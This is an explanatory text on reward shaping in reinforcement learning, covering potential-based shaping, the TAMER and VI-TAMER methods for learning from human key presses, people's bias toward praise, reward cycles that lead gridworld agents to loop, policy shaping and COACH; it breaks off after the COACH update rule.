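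A designer who knows the task well can sometimes safely use a simpler bonus. If the maze's exit gives a reward of 5, the plain +0.1 bonus does no harm, because leaving earns more than pacing from every cell. But suppose the exit has a sticky door that opens on only one try in ten. For an agent next to the door, trying until it opens is now worth 4.68, while pacing is worth 4.97. A designer who didn't know about the door couldn't tell that the bonus was unsafe. With the potential-based reward, the agent would keep trying the door.

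The original proof assumed that the designer knew nothing about the dynamics, so that a move might lead from any state to any other. In a maze, however, an agent can only move between adjacent cells. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, weakened the assumption and proved that potentials remain the only safe choice even for a designer who knows that the task is a gridworld but not where the walls are. They also compared the potential to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another doesn't depend on the path. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the full set of reward changes that leave the best policies unchanged in a given task when the designer knows the dynamics.

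### Where the episode ends

The telescoped sum still contains the potential of the final state, which is harmless only if the agent can't change that potential by choosing where to finish. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent gets 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second, so for any γ above about 0.1 it prefers the worthless one.

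Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, even if a time limit ended it. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. The maze's exit already has a potential of zero, but a potential learned from data may not be zero where an episode ends. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises designers to set it to zero there explicitly.

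*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that under this rule, when only reaching the goal earns a reward, all episodes that end without reaching it have the same return. An agent that stops one step short of the exit therefore gets no more than one that never leaves the start. The paper's method drops the zero condition, giving up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

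Setting the final potential to zero can also make a disaster look attractive for a moment. The loose floor panel from the previous section is five steps along the top row, and the cell before it has a potential of −0.6. If the panel breaks the robot and ends the episode, the potential rises to zero and the robot immediately receives +0.6, compared with 0.105 for an ordinary step forward. Breaking gains nothing overall, because the shaping rewards add up to 1 either way, but an agent that has just begun to learn doesn't have accurate estimates of what it is giving up.

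Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured this effect in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. They trained agents on two nine-by-nine grids, one crossed by a wall and the other by a line of lava, with a single gap in the wall and in the lava. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. The agents saw only a small window of the grid, either seven by seven cells or five by five. The table gives the results on the lava grid with the larger window, averaged over ten training runs for each reward.

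| Reward added to the goal reward | Success after training | Early episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 22.5% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 61% | 53.3% |
| Potential from shortest path | 93% | 28.9% |
| Plain bonus for straight-line progress, no charge for retreating | 0% | 7.7% |

The plain bonus used the same distance as the straight-line potential, so the difference in results came from the form of the reward. In the 20 runs with the plain bonus, no agent learned either task, and the trained agents looped in nearly every episode. The looping is probably why they avoided the lava.

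The straight-line potential removed the positive cycles, but it showed no sign of speeding up learning on this grid, and it more than doubled the early deaths. The straight line to the goal crosses the lava, while the shortest path goes through the gap.

### Choosing a potential

The guarantee covers every potential, including ones that don't help the agent learn. In the seven-by-seven maze, a potential based on straight-line distance to the exit would have a local peak on the left-hand side, level with the exit. Five cells of wall separate that cell from the exit, and both of the agent's possible moves from there increase its straight-line distance. The designer could use shortest-path distance instead, but would need a map of the maze to calculate it.

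Ng and colleagues recommend a potential close to the true value of each state, which is the return the agent can expect if it acts as well as possible from there. If the two are equal, the best move in every state has a shaped value of zero and all the others are negative, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. A designer who knew all these values would already have solved the task, so for tests on an open grid where moves sometimes went astray, Ng and colleagues used a rough estimate. They divided the number of steps to the goal by 0.8, because each attempted step made about 0.8 steps of progress on average.

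*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first appeared in 2003) showed that a Q-learning agent doesn't need the extra rewards, because the designer can add Φ(s) to the initial table entries for each state instead. Suppose two agents learn with α = 0.5. The first starts with zeros in its table and receives shaping rewards. When it first steps right from the start of the maze, the entry for that move rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.109 = 0.0545. The second gets no shaping rewards, but its entries begin at −1 in the start cell and −0.9 in the next one. The same step changes its entry by 0.5 × (0 + 0.99 × (−0.9) + 1), which is also 0.0545. Wiewiora proved by induction that the changes stay equal as long as the agents have the same experiences. Nearly all common rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between a state's entries, so under those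 rules both agents also choose actions in the same way.

A potential can therefore slow learning, just as bad initial values can. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this can happen even with a perfect potential. They used the true state values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid and changed only the initial table entries. The agent quickly found good routes when every entry started at 0, but it had not converged after 100,000 steps when every entry started at 1 or every entry started at −1. When entries start at 1, every move turns out worse than its entry predicted, so the agent has to keep trying them all. When they start at −1, even a poor move turns out better than predicted, so the agent tends to repeat it.

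Their remedy is to add a suitable constant to the potential everywhere except at the end of the episode. It worked well when the agent was rewarded only for reaching the goal. With a penalty of 1 per step, some runs converged very quickly and others never converged. In this setting, the constant made the potentials strongly negative, so the agent received a large reward whenever an episode ended, for whatever reason. Some agents kept returning to a cell where the time limit had cut off an earlier episode.

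Khabibullaev and Dandekar also found an unexplained failure. On the grid with the wall, all ten agents with the smaller window learned the task without shaping. With the shortest-path potential, three out of ten got stuck in loops and never learned. The researchers suspected that the cause was the small positive reward this potential gives an agent for standing still far from the goal. They shifted the potential to turn that reward into a penalty, but two out of ten runs still failed.

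### Shaping a running robot

Most of this evidence comes from small grids. Jeon, Heim and colleagues tried both kinds of shaping on a simulated humanoid robot that had to run at a commanded speed, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They added rewards for keeping the body upright and at a height of 0.60 metres, and for using the legs symmetrically. In one version the robot received these rewards directly at every moment. In the other the rewards served as potentials, so the robot received only the changes in them. The researchers trained each version ten times.

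The potentials sped up learning only slightly. Their main advantage was that they were easier to tune. When the researchers varied the weight of each shaping reward from a tenth to ten times its normal value, the potential-based version changed far less than the direct one. Its variance between training runs was also about half as large (0.946 against 1.905). The direct rewards made the designers' suggested height part of the goal, and the robot ran at an average of 0.596 metres, almost exactly that height. With potentials, it settled at 0.639 metres and earned slightly more of the base reward.

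Jeon and colleagues gave up the strict guarantee to get these results. They found that discounting inside the shaping formula made training unstable, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the agent still discounted its return. This is the same shortcut as subtracting 0.1 for each step away in the maze, which let the agent gain 0.001 per loop.

### Errors in the base reward

Shaping with a potential does not change the best policy, even if that policy is wrong. In the maze with the painters, the shaped returns are 1.914 for the short route and 1.878 for the detour, so the agent still learns to walk through the wet paint, and with a good potential it only learns to do so sooner. Shaping also does not break the tie between the two routes at γ = 1.

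Lowering the potential of the painters' three cells would not protect them, because the agent would get back on leaving the reward it lost on entering. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried something similar by lowering the straight-line potential next to the lava. The change made no measurable difference to learning speed, and 56% of early episodes ended in lava, compared with 53% before. In the maze, a penalty of 0.02 in the base reward for entering each of the painters' cells would be enough to send the agent round the bottom.

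## Training an agent by reward and punishment from a person

A person watching the agent can press a minus key when it walks into the wet paint, even if the designer never thought to penalise the painters' cells. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced a method for this called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The agent gets no programmed reward and learns the task only from the trainer's key presses, each worth +1 or −1, so the trainer decides what the task is and can change it partway through.

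### How TAMER learns from key presses

TAMER divides the reward from each key press among the agent's recent actions, fits a model that predicts the trainer's reward, and then takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

A trainer can judge each action separately if the agent acts every few seconds, but people react too slowly to do this at several actions per second. TAMER therefore splits each piece of feedback among recent actions, giving each a share equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it. In their later maze experiments, Knox and Stone assumed a reaction delay of 0.15 to 0.4 seconds, with every value equally likely, and their robot took a step about every 0.8 seconds.

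Suppose a trainer presses the plus button 0.3 seconds after a step begins. The event that prompted the press happened between 0.4 and 0.15 seconds before the press. That window covers the last 0.1 seconds of the previous step and the first 0.15 seconds of the current one, so the previous step gets 40% of the point and the current step gets 60%. The shares of a press always add up to 1. An action gets shares from every press near it, so three quick presses give a stronger reward than one.

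Each action's total becomes an example for supervised learning: in this cell, this action earned this much from the trainer. The simplest model would store one number for each action in each cell and move it part of the way towards each new example:

R̂(s, a) ← R̂(s, a) + 0.2 × [h − R̂(s, a)]

Here h is the total reward the trainer gave for the action, and R̂(s, a) is the predicted reward. Knox and Stone used the same step size of 0.2 in the maze, with a model that also generalised slightly to neighbouring cells.

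The rule is the Q-learning update with γ = 0 and h in place of the reward. On the *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone explain how to turn an ordinary learning program into a TAMER agent. The first step is to set γ to 0, and the second is to switch off random exploration.

The agent can still find new moves without it. At the start of the seven-by-seven maze, all four predictions are zero, so the agent's first choice is arbitrary. If it steps down and the trainer presses minus, the prediction for "down" falls to −0.2, and the agent tries something else on its next visit. If it then steps right and the trainer presses plus, the prediction for "right" rises to 0.2, and the agent keeps stepping right until the trainer objects. But a trainer who doesn't know about a better move has no reason to guide the agent towards it.

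Knox and Stone designed TAMER agents to ignore future reward. With a reward at the exit, the learning algorithm needs many episodes to assign credit to the right earlier moves. A human trainer can consider where a move leads before pressing a key, so Knox and Stone treat the key press as a direct judgement of the move, including its long-term effects.

Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris. By the third game, their agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. The strongest automatic method in the comparison had cleared almost none by that stage, although it reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent's play further.

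Nineteen people also trained agents on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills until it is fast enough to climb one. Their agents did better than ordinary learning algorithms for the first five episodes, but then the best-tuned algorithm caught up. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

Newer systems have extended the method to harder tasks. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2018 version that used deep neural networks to learn from screen images in short training sessions. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) builds on GUIDE, a system that fits a reward model to a person's ratings so that the agent can keep learning after the person leaves.

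### Planning with a person's reward

A TAMER trainer has to teach the right move in every cell. If the trainer in the painters' maze presses plus when the agent reaches the exit, minus when it steps into wet paint, and nothing otherwise, the agent will have preferences only in the cells next to the exit and the paint, because its predictions everywhere else will be zero. To get it to take the detour, the trainer would have to teach it the whole way round. An agent that planned ahead could work out the detour from the presses at the exit and the paint alone.

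Knox and Stone built such an agent and called it VI-TAMER, after a standard planning method called value iteration. It fits the same model of the trainer's reward, but uses the model as the reward function of a Markov decision process. The agent knows where each move leads, and it repeatedly updates a value for every cell:

V(s) ← max over a of [R̂(s, a) + γV(s′)]

It then takes the action with the highest value in the bracket. If γ = 0, the second term is zero and VI-TAMER behaves like TAMER. Knox and Stone could therefore vary the discount factor without changing the rest of the program.

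Knox and Stone had noticed that every earlier project with human trainers discounted the future heavily. Most used a discount factor γ between 0.7 and 0.9. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 13% of its value. Nobody had pointed out this pattern or explained it. Knox and Stone suspected that the reason was the way people give rewards.

### People reward more than they punish

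In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated kitchen robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The participants sent rewards between −1 and +1 by dragging a bar up or down, and Sophie learned from these rewards by Q-learning with a discount factor of γ = 0.75. On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive.

Most participants (16 of 18, according to Knox and Stone) already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, before Sophie behaved correctly. This went against the researchers' first assumption, that people were praising Sophie for getting better. Some participants said they thought Sophie would learn better from praise. Others may have given up on punishment because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it.

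In their earlier TAMER data from 27 Tetris trainers and 19 Mountain Car trainers, Knox and Stone found that 45 of the 46 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more praise than punishment. TAMER agents respond quickly to punishment, so a lack of response to it is unlikely to fully explain why trainers favored praise.

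More recent studies also find the bias toward positive feedback, though not in everyone. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. Half the recordings showed clear failures. The average ratio of positive to negative feedback was 1.71 for a robot with a plain face and 2.65 for one with a cute face, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.061).

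In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (Knierim, Mitra and colleagues, 2024), trainers could use only the words "yes" and "no". Together, the 14 trainers clearly said "yes" more often, but only five showed a significant bias individually. Nearly all the trainers said "no" more loudly than "yes", so counting the words may understate how strongly they punished the agent.

This bias is dangerous for an agent that plans far ahead. A trainer who praises good steps and doesn't punish bad ones gives much the same reward as the plain progress bonus of the previous section. At γ = 0.99, a loop that averages +0.5 per step is worth about 50, and at γ = 1 any loop with a net gain is worth more than reaching the goal. A trainer could prevent this by punishing enough to cancel the praise on every possible loop, but Knox and Stone thought that would be "severely unnatural".

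Knox and Stone first checked the idea on old data. They kept the reward models of the 19 Mountain Car trainers fixed and trained new agents on them with discount factors from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, the agents performed as badly as possible with all 19 models, never reaching the goal before the time limit ended the episode. At γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18 of the models. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the γ = 1 agents, and each one was going round in circles.

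The trainers had originally taught agents with γ = 0 and might have given different feedback to an agent that planned ahead. To account for this, people had to train agents from the beginning at each discount factor.

### Five discount factors in one maze

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, ran that experiment on the grid of 30 cells whose shortest path takes 19 steps. They recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and introduced them to Kermitbot, a robot frog that had to find water as fast as possible. The trainers first steered the robot to the water three times themselves, then practised training it. They knew that rapid presses gave a stronger signal, but not what number each key stood for. Trainers whose robots ranked in the top half earned 25% more.

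Each trainer worked with one of five discount factors, chosen at random. The session ended when the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps (about four minutes). After Knox and Stone removed faulty records and people who had given almost no feedback, 42 trainers remained.

Success fell as γ rose. Agents with γ = 0 were significantly more likely to reach the goal all five times than agents with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was too small to distinguish from chance with groups of this size. Knox and Stone then searched each trainer's final reward model for positive reward cycles and found at least one in 35 of the 42 models.

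| Discount factor during training | Trainers | Reward models with a positive cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 |

Every trainer in the most successful group had created a cycle. This does little harm at γ = 0, because the agent never adds up the rewards around the cycle and only needs the right move to have the highest predicted reward in each cell. If the same ten agents had switched to γ = 1, none of them would have gone to the goal.

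At each discount factor γ, Knox and Stone found that every agent that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than every agent that did. The higher γ was, the lower the ratio at which agents failed. An agent that is praised on most steps stops receiving praise when the episode ends, so it gets more reward by staying away from the goal. If the trainer mostly punishes, the agent does better to reach the goal because that ends the punishment, as with a penalty of 1 per step.

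Some trainers seem to have discovered this during the session. All trainers at γ = 0 gave more reward than punishment, while most at γ = 0.99 and above gave more punishment. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group wrote that the reward key had little effect and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." Still, half of the trainers who mostly punished had left a positive cycle in the maze.

A designer could remove every cycle by making all human reward negative. Knox and Stone rejected this because it assumes that every way of ending an episode is a success. If the maze had a pit, the agent would head for the pit or the goal, whichever was closer, and the trainer could not tell it which one was the goal.

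### Sending the agent back to the start

Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, instead changed what happens at the goal. When the agent reaches it, the next state is the start cell, and rewards from the next run through the maze count towards the same return. The agent therefore treats the task as *continuing*, meaning that it has no end, and no longer loses future praise by reaching the goal.

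The seven-by-seven maze shows the effect. In the earlier example with the sign error, the agent got +0.1 for every step and +1 at the exit, with γ = 0.99. The table compares the returns when the exit ends the episode and when it leads back to the start.

| Behaviour | Exit ends the episode | Exit leads back to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 1.87 | 19.55 |
| Detour | 2.19 | 16.69 |
| Wandering for ever | 10 | 10 |

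When the exit leads back to the start, every behaviour collects the step bonus for ever, which is worth 10 in total. The bonus therefore no longer affects which behaviour the agent chooses, and reaching the exit most often earns the most reward. But this only cancels the effect of praise given equally for every step. If a trainer gave +0.5 for each step between two particular cells, pacing between them would be worth 50, and the agent would still do it.

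Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with this change and 107 trainers. The agents now did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. They did somewhat worse at γ = 1, as one would expect, since an endless sum of undiscounted rewards doesn't distinguish well between behaviours. Agents that received more praise had tended to fail in the earlier experiment, but now, for γ up to 0.9, they were more likely to succeed. By Knox and Stone's account, this was the first time anyone had successfully trained a far-sighted agent with live human reward.

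### What short-sighted and far-sighted agents learn

All the discount factors below 1 now gave similar results on the original task, so Knox and Stone looked for differences on tasks the trainers hadn't taught. They tested the agents that had reached the goal five times within 300 steps, starting each one from ten cells away from the shortest path. Many agents would never have visited these cells in training. Of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten cells. Agents with lower discount factors did so less often.

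In another test, Knox and Stone put an obstacle two cells below the goal, which blocked the shortest path but left a longer one open. Nine of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 found the longer path, compared with one of 14 with γ = 0.9, one of 12 with γ = 1, and none with γ below 0.9.

A far-sighted agent can do this because planning carries the value of the goal back through the map, even to cells where the trainer never pressed a key. In those cells, a short-sighted agent can rely only on what its model generalises from nearby cells. However, the comparison isn't entirely fair, since agents with different discount factors may have visited different cells in training. The agents also had a correct map, which someone training a robot in an unfamiliar building might not be able to supply.

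Ten of the far-sighted agents still failed when the path was blocked, perhaps partly because of how people give reward. Many participants said they rewarded the robot for moving as they would have moved. If the reward is +1 for following the trainer's route and −1 for leaving it, even a perfect planner can't infer from the reward why the trainer chose that route. The agent learns the goal only if some of the reward depends on reaching it.

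The choice of γ therefore changes what the trainer has to do. With γ = 0, the trainer must dictate each move, and the agent is unlikely to find a better route than the trainer knows. But learning is simple and fast, and generous praise does little damage. With γ near 1, the trainer can convey the goal with fewer, simpler rewards, and the agent may find a route the trainer hadn't thought of. However, the agent's behavior then depends on the balance of all the trainer's rewards, including ones given just to encourage it.

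### When planning favours nearby cells

VI-TAMER worked partly because the maze was small. Updating every cell many times per step is impossible in a task with millions of states. Knox and Stone therefore built a variant, aVI-TAMER, that plans by simulating paths of up to 40 steps from the agent's current cell, so most of its updates go to cells the agent can reach soon. Many common algorithms share this bias toward nearby states, including Q-learning, which updates only the states the agent visits.

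The variant, aVI-TAMER, did much worse. In the continuing maze with γ = 0.99, its median agent took 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for the median agent with full planning. The variant also made fewer updates per step, but Knox and Stone doubted that this was the reason, because four times as many updates would have deepened its exhaustive search by less than one step.

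They blame the bias towards praise. All values start at zero, and generous praise raises the values of the cells the agent visits. Unvisited cells stay at zero and look worse, so the agent turns back towards familiar cells, which then receive more updates. The trainer can't reward moves near the goal because the agent never gets there.

High initial values would encourage exploration, as they did for Q-learning with an exit reward. But with a human trainer, the agent would keep trying moves that the trainer had punished, and would seem not to be learning. Knox and Stone suggest a milder version, starting predictions near the average reward the trainer gives, but they didn't test it.

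Sending the agent back to the start also helped less with aVI-TAMER, whose success rates were about the same whether or not reaching the goal ended the episode. Learning may have been more stable in the continuing task, where four of 11 agents that had found the shortest path later lapsed into worse behaviour, compared with seven of nine when episodes ended. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. In a continuing version of Mountain Car, agents with a similar bias improved at every γ from 0.3 upwards, but still did badly above 0.9. Knox and Stone therefore recommended short-sighted learning for practical use and research into far-sighted learning in continuing tasks.

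Knox and Stone's last experiment added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. They compared full and local planning at γ = 0.99 in episodic and continuing tasks, using 59 trainers in all. Full planning in the continuing task again did best. But when falling into the pit or reaching the goal ended the episode, the local planner was significantly more likely than the full planner to reach the goal ten times. Knox and Stone suspect that the full planner was better at finding the positive cycles in its trainer's rewards. As they put it, "failing to achieve an undesirable objective can be better than achieving it." A trainer who tests a reward on a weak planner may therefore see good behaviour that disappears when a stronger planner learns from the same key presses.

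## What people mean when they reward an agent

The far-sighted agents that went round in circles were collecting praise, as their algorithm required, but their trainers may have meant the praise differently. Someone who gives a dog a biscuit for walking towards the house may want to make the walk worthwhile, or to show the dog that it is going the right way. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), treated these two purposes as rival hypotheses about how people teach. Under the first, people use feedback as an *incentive*, choosing rewards and punishments so that a learner who collects as much reward as possible ends up doing the task. Under the second, they use it as a *signal* and expect the learner to work out which behaviour they have in mind.

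Both hypotheses predict the same feedback when someone teaches a single action, such as pressing a lever once. Their predictions differ when the learner can go back and earn the same praise again. A teacher who uses rewards as incentives should avoid these positive reward cycles, or at least remove them once the learner starts exploiting them, while a teacher who uses rewards as signals has no reason to worry about them.

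### The same feedback for two learners

Ho and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog in a garden of nine tiles. S marks the start, H the house, P the rest of the path and G the flower beds.

```
P P H
P G G
S G G
```

The dog should go up twice and then right twice. Suppose the teacher gives +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one, and counts stepping out of the flower beds onto the path as correct.

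A learner that treats this feedback as an incentive calculates ordinary action values, with the teacher's feedback as the reward. With γ = 0.9, the dog has better things to do than go home:

| Behaviour from the start | Feedback | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the house | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 3.44 |
| Up, up, right, down, down, left, for ever | +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1, repeated | 4.09 |
| Up once, then up, right, down, left, for ever | +1, then +1, +1, −1, +1, repeated | 5.76 |

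Even on the tile next to the house, going in earns 1, while circling through the middle of the garden earns 4.18.

A learner that treats the feedback as a signal asks which target policy the teacher has in mind. A target policy π* names one correct move for each tile, and the garden has 2,592 of them. After a history h of moves and feedback, Bayes' rule gives each one the probability

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

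Here P(π*) is the policy's probability before any feedback, and the product is the likelihood of all the feedback under that policy. In their later experiments, Ho and colleagues gave feedback f a likelihood of 1/(1 + e⁻²ᶠ) if the move was correct under π* and 1/(1 + e²ᶠ) if it was wrong. A reward of +1 therefore has a likelihood of 0.88 for a correct move and 0.12 for a wrong one. In each tile, the learner takes the move with the highest total probability of being correct.

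Suppose the dog is on the tile next to the house and considers its three moves equally likely to be correct. It steps down into the flowers and gets −1. The probability that "down" is correct falls from 33% to 6%, and "left" and "right" rise to 47% each. On its next visit it steps right into the house and gets +1, which raises "right" to 87%. The calculation never adds up future rewards, so the dog has no incentive to repeat the loop.

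The signal learner can also fail when the teacher uses an incentive scheme. If the teacher rewards only entering the house and punishes only entering the flower beds, the reward maximiser learns the route. But the signal learner gets zero feedback for its moves along the path, which leaves all its probabilities unchanged.

### How people taught the dog

In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 dogs make one move each, together covering every possible move in the garden. They responded to each move on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). They also judged whether a dog would prefer certain sequences of feedback to no feedback. For example, 25 of the 39 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings and two praises than no feedback.

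Ho and colleagues used these judgements to count the positive reward cycles that people had knowingly created. A loop counted if the teacher would expect a dog to enjoy its feedback overall. By this count, 36 of the 39 people had created at least one. The six-move loop in the table earned an average of +1.20.

Rewarding correct moves was enough to create the cycles, even though participants also often punished wrong ones. Trainers in earlier experiments had mostly given more praise than punishment, but these participants' responses averaged −0.03 over all the moves, so an excess of praise doesn't explain the result.

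One group of 15 participants rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the signal hypothesis predicts. Another group of 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. The other eight fell into several smaller groups. An earlier report on the experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, grouped the same number of participants slightly differently and found only one whose feedback looked like an incentive scheme.

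The 16 people who rewarded permitted tiles mostly understood the task, since 11 of them mentioned the house when they described what the dog should learn. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first. Their feedback would let a reward maximiser earn praise for ever by pacing back and forth along the path. It would also be a problem for the signal learner described above, which would infer from equal rewards in both directions that both were equally likely to be correct.

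Experiment 1b checked whether the labels on the scale mattered, since a shock seems more like an incentive and a scolding more like a message. Forty people used a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 used a purely verbal one. Almost the same number knowingly created a cycle in each group, 36 with the physical scale and 35 with the verbal one.

### Teachers kept rewarding the loop

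Ho and colleagues tested whether people praise every step at first and withdraw the praise once the dog has learned, as a sensible user of incentives might. They had people train one dog over several game days, with its improvement scripted in advance. After two days of perfect performance, the dog still earned an average of +0.67 for walking the six-move loop. In a longer version with seven perfect days, it earned +0.19 for the loop, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. By then, rewards for the correct steps before the last one had fallen, but they still averaged about 0.4.

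In the third set of experiments, people taught learners that could exploit their feedback. There were three versions, and in each one 180 people each taught one of six algorithms for ten game days. Four of the algorithms maximised reward and two inferred the target policy. In one version the dog moved at random a fifth of the time, and in another it never moved at random. The third version replaced the dog with a muddy four-year-old called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on the carpet.

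People got every kind of learner to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at getting the signal learners to finish the route. The reward maximisers tended to walk up and down collecting praise, and their teachers didn't reduce it in response. In the version with random moves, people even gave slightly more praise to the reward maximisers that could plan ahead, which were especially good at exploiting it.

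All six algorithms could learn this task. Simulated teachers had taught it to them by giving a large reward for entering the house and punishing steps backwards or into the flowers.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that people design their feedback for a reward maximiser, but they don't settle what people do instead. About as many people rewarded permitted tiles as correct moves, and Ho and colleagues accept that teachers may mix incentives and signals. A signal's meaning probably also depends on the incentive, since few people would use a shock to mean "well done". The participants had only ten short days to discover how their learner worked. Some of Knox and Stone's trainers, who also taught reward-maximising agents, did learn to rely on punishment.

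Signals have practical advantages for both the learner and the teacher. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a toddler who keeps trying to open a box after her encouraging mother has left the room. A learner that only wanted the encouragement would have no reason to continue. With signals, the teacher also doesn't have to use punishment to cancel every loop of actions that earns net reward, which gets harder as the task grows.

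### Policy shaping counts the labels

An algorithm can use feedback as evidence about the right action without considering every possible policy. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), did this for an agent that also learns from a programmed reward. A person labels some of the agent's moves "right" or "wrong". For each move in each state, the agent keeps Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, and calculates the probability that the move is good:

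P(good) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

C is the probability that any one label is correct. With C = 0.7, the probability that the action is right is 0.7 after one "right" label, 0.84 after two and 0.93 after three. After one "wrong" label, it is 0.3. If C = 0.5, the labels are no better than coin tosses, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many there are.

The agent multiplies this probability by the one it has learned from the programmed reward, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose an agent in the painters' maze has learned from the exit reward to choose the short route with probability 0.8 and the detour with probability 0.2. The trainer labels the short route "wrong" twice and the detour "right" twice. The short route now has a weight of 0.8 × 0.155 = 0.124 and the detour 0.2 × 0.845 = 0.169, so the agent takes the detour 58% of the time. One more label of each kind raises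 that to 76%.

Griffith and colleagues tested the method on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated teacher. Their experiments assumed that each state has only one correct action. With a perfect label after every move, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, where zero is the score of the same agent without a teacher. Turning the labels into extra reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When many labels were wrong, policy shaping did about as well as the untaught agent or better, while the other methods sometimes did much worse. However, policy shaping had the advantage of being given the correct value of C.

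Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, replaced the simulated teacher with 26 people, who labelled moves in videos of Pac-Man games. The researchers fixed C at 0.7. The table gives the agent's average score over 1,000 games of learning on two boards.

| Teacher | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

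The people did better because they recognised several ways to win. The simulated teacher used a single winning policy and labelled good moves "wrong" if they departed from it.

People also said nothing about 30% of the moves on average, so the agent needs a rule for interpreting silence. It learned faster when it counted silence as approval, even when people had been told that it would take silence as criticism. This doesn't show that people use silence to approve, because the moves in the videos were better than random ones, and an agent could gain from treating any of them as good.

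### COACH compares a move with current behaviour

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people's judgement of a move changes with the learner's behaviour, whereas policy shaping treats a label as a lasting judgement. In the experiment, people trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. For the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, fairly well or perfectly, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but slow route.

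People whose dog had behaved badly gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8 on a scale from −50 to +50. People whose dog had always taken the slow route gave it an average of −18.3, and those whose dog had been perfect gave it −10.8. An algorithm that treated these responses as fixed labels would receive contradictory labels for the same step.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that such feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action:

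A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the expected return if it follows that policy from the first action. As a simple example, we can treat a whole route through the seven-by-seven maze as a single action, with a reward of −1 per step.

| What the agent does now | Current value | Advantage of the 14-step detour |
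|---|---|---|
| Wanders for 30 steps | −30 | +16 |
| Takes the detour | −14 | 0 |
| Takes the 10-step route | −10 | −4 |

A trainer who follows this pattern praises the detour while it is an improvement and criticises it once the agent has learned a better route. Praise for the best route also fades as the agent adopts it, because the route's advantage over the agent's current behaviour falls to zero.

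Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the trainer's feedback f directly to change the policy:

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

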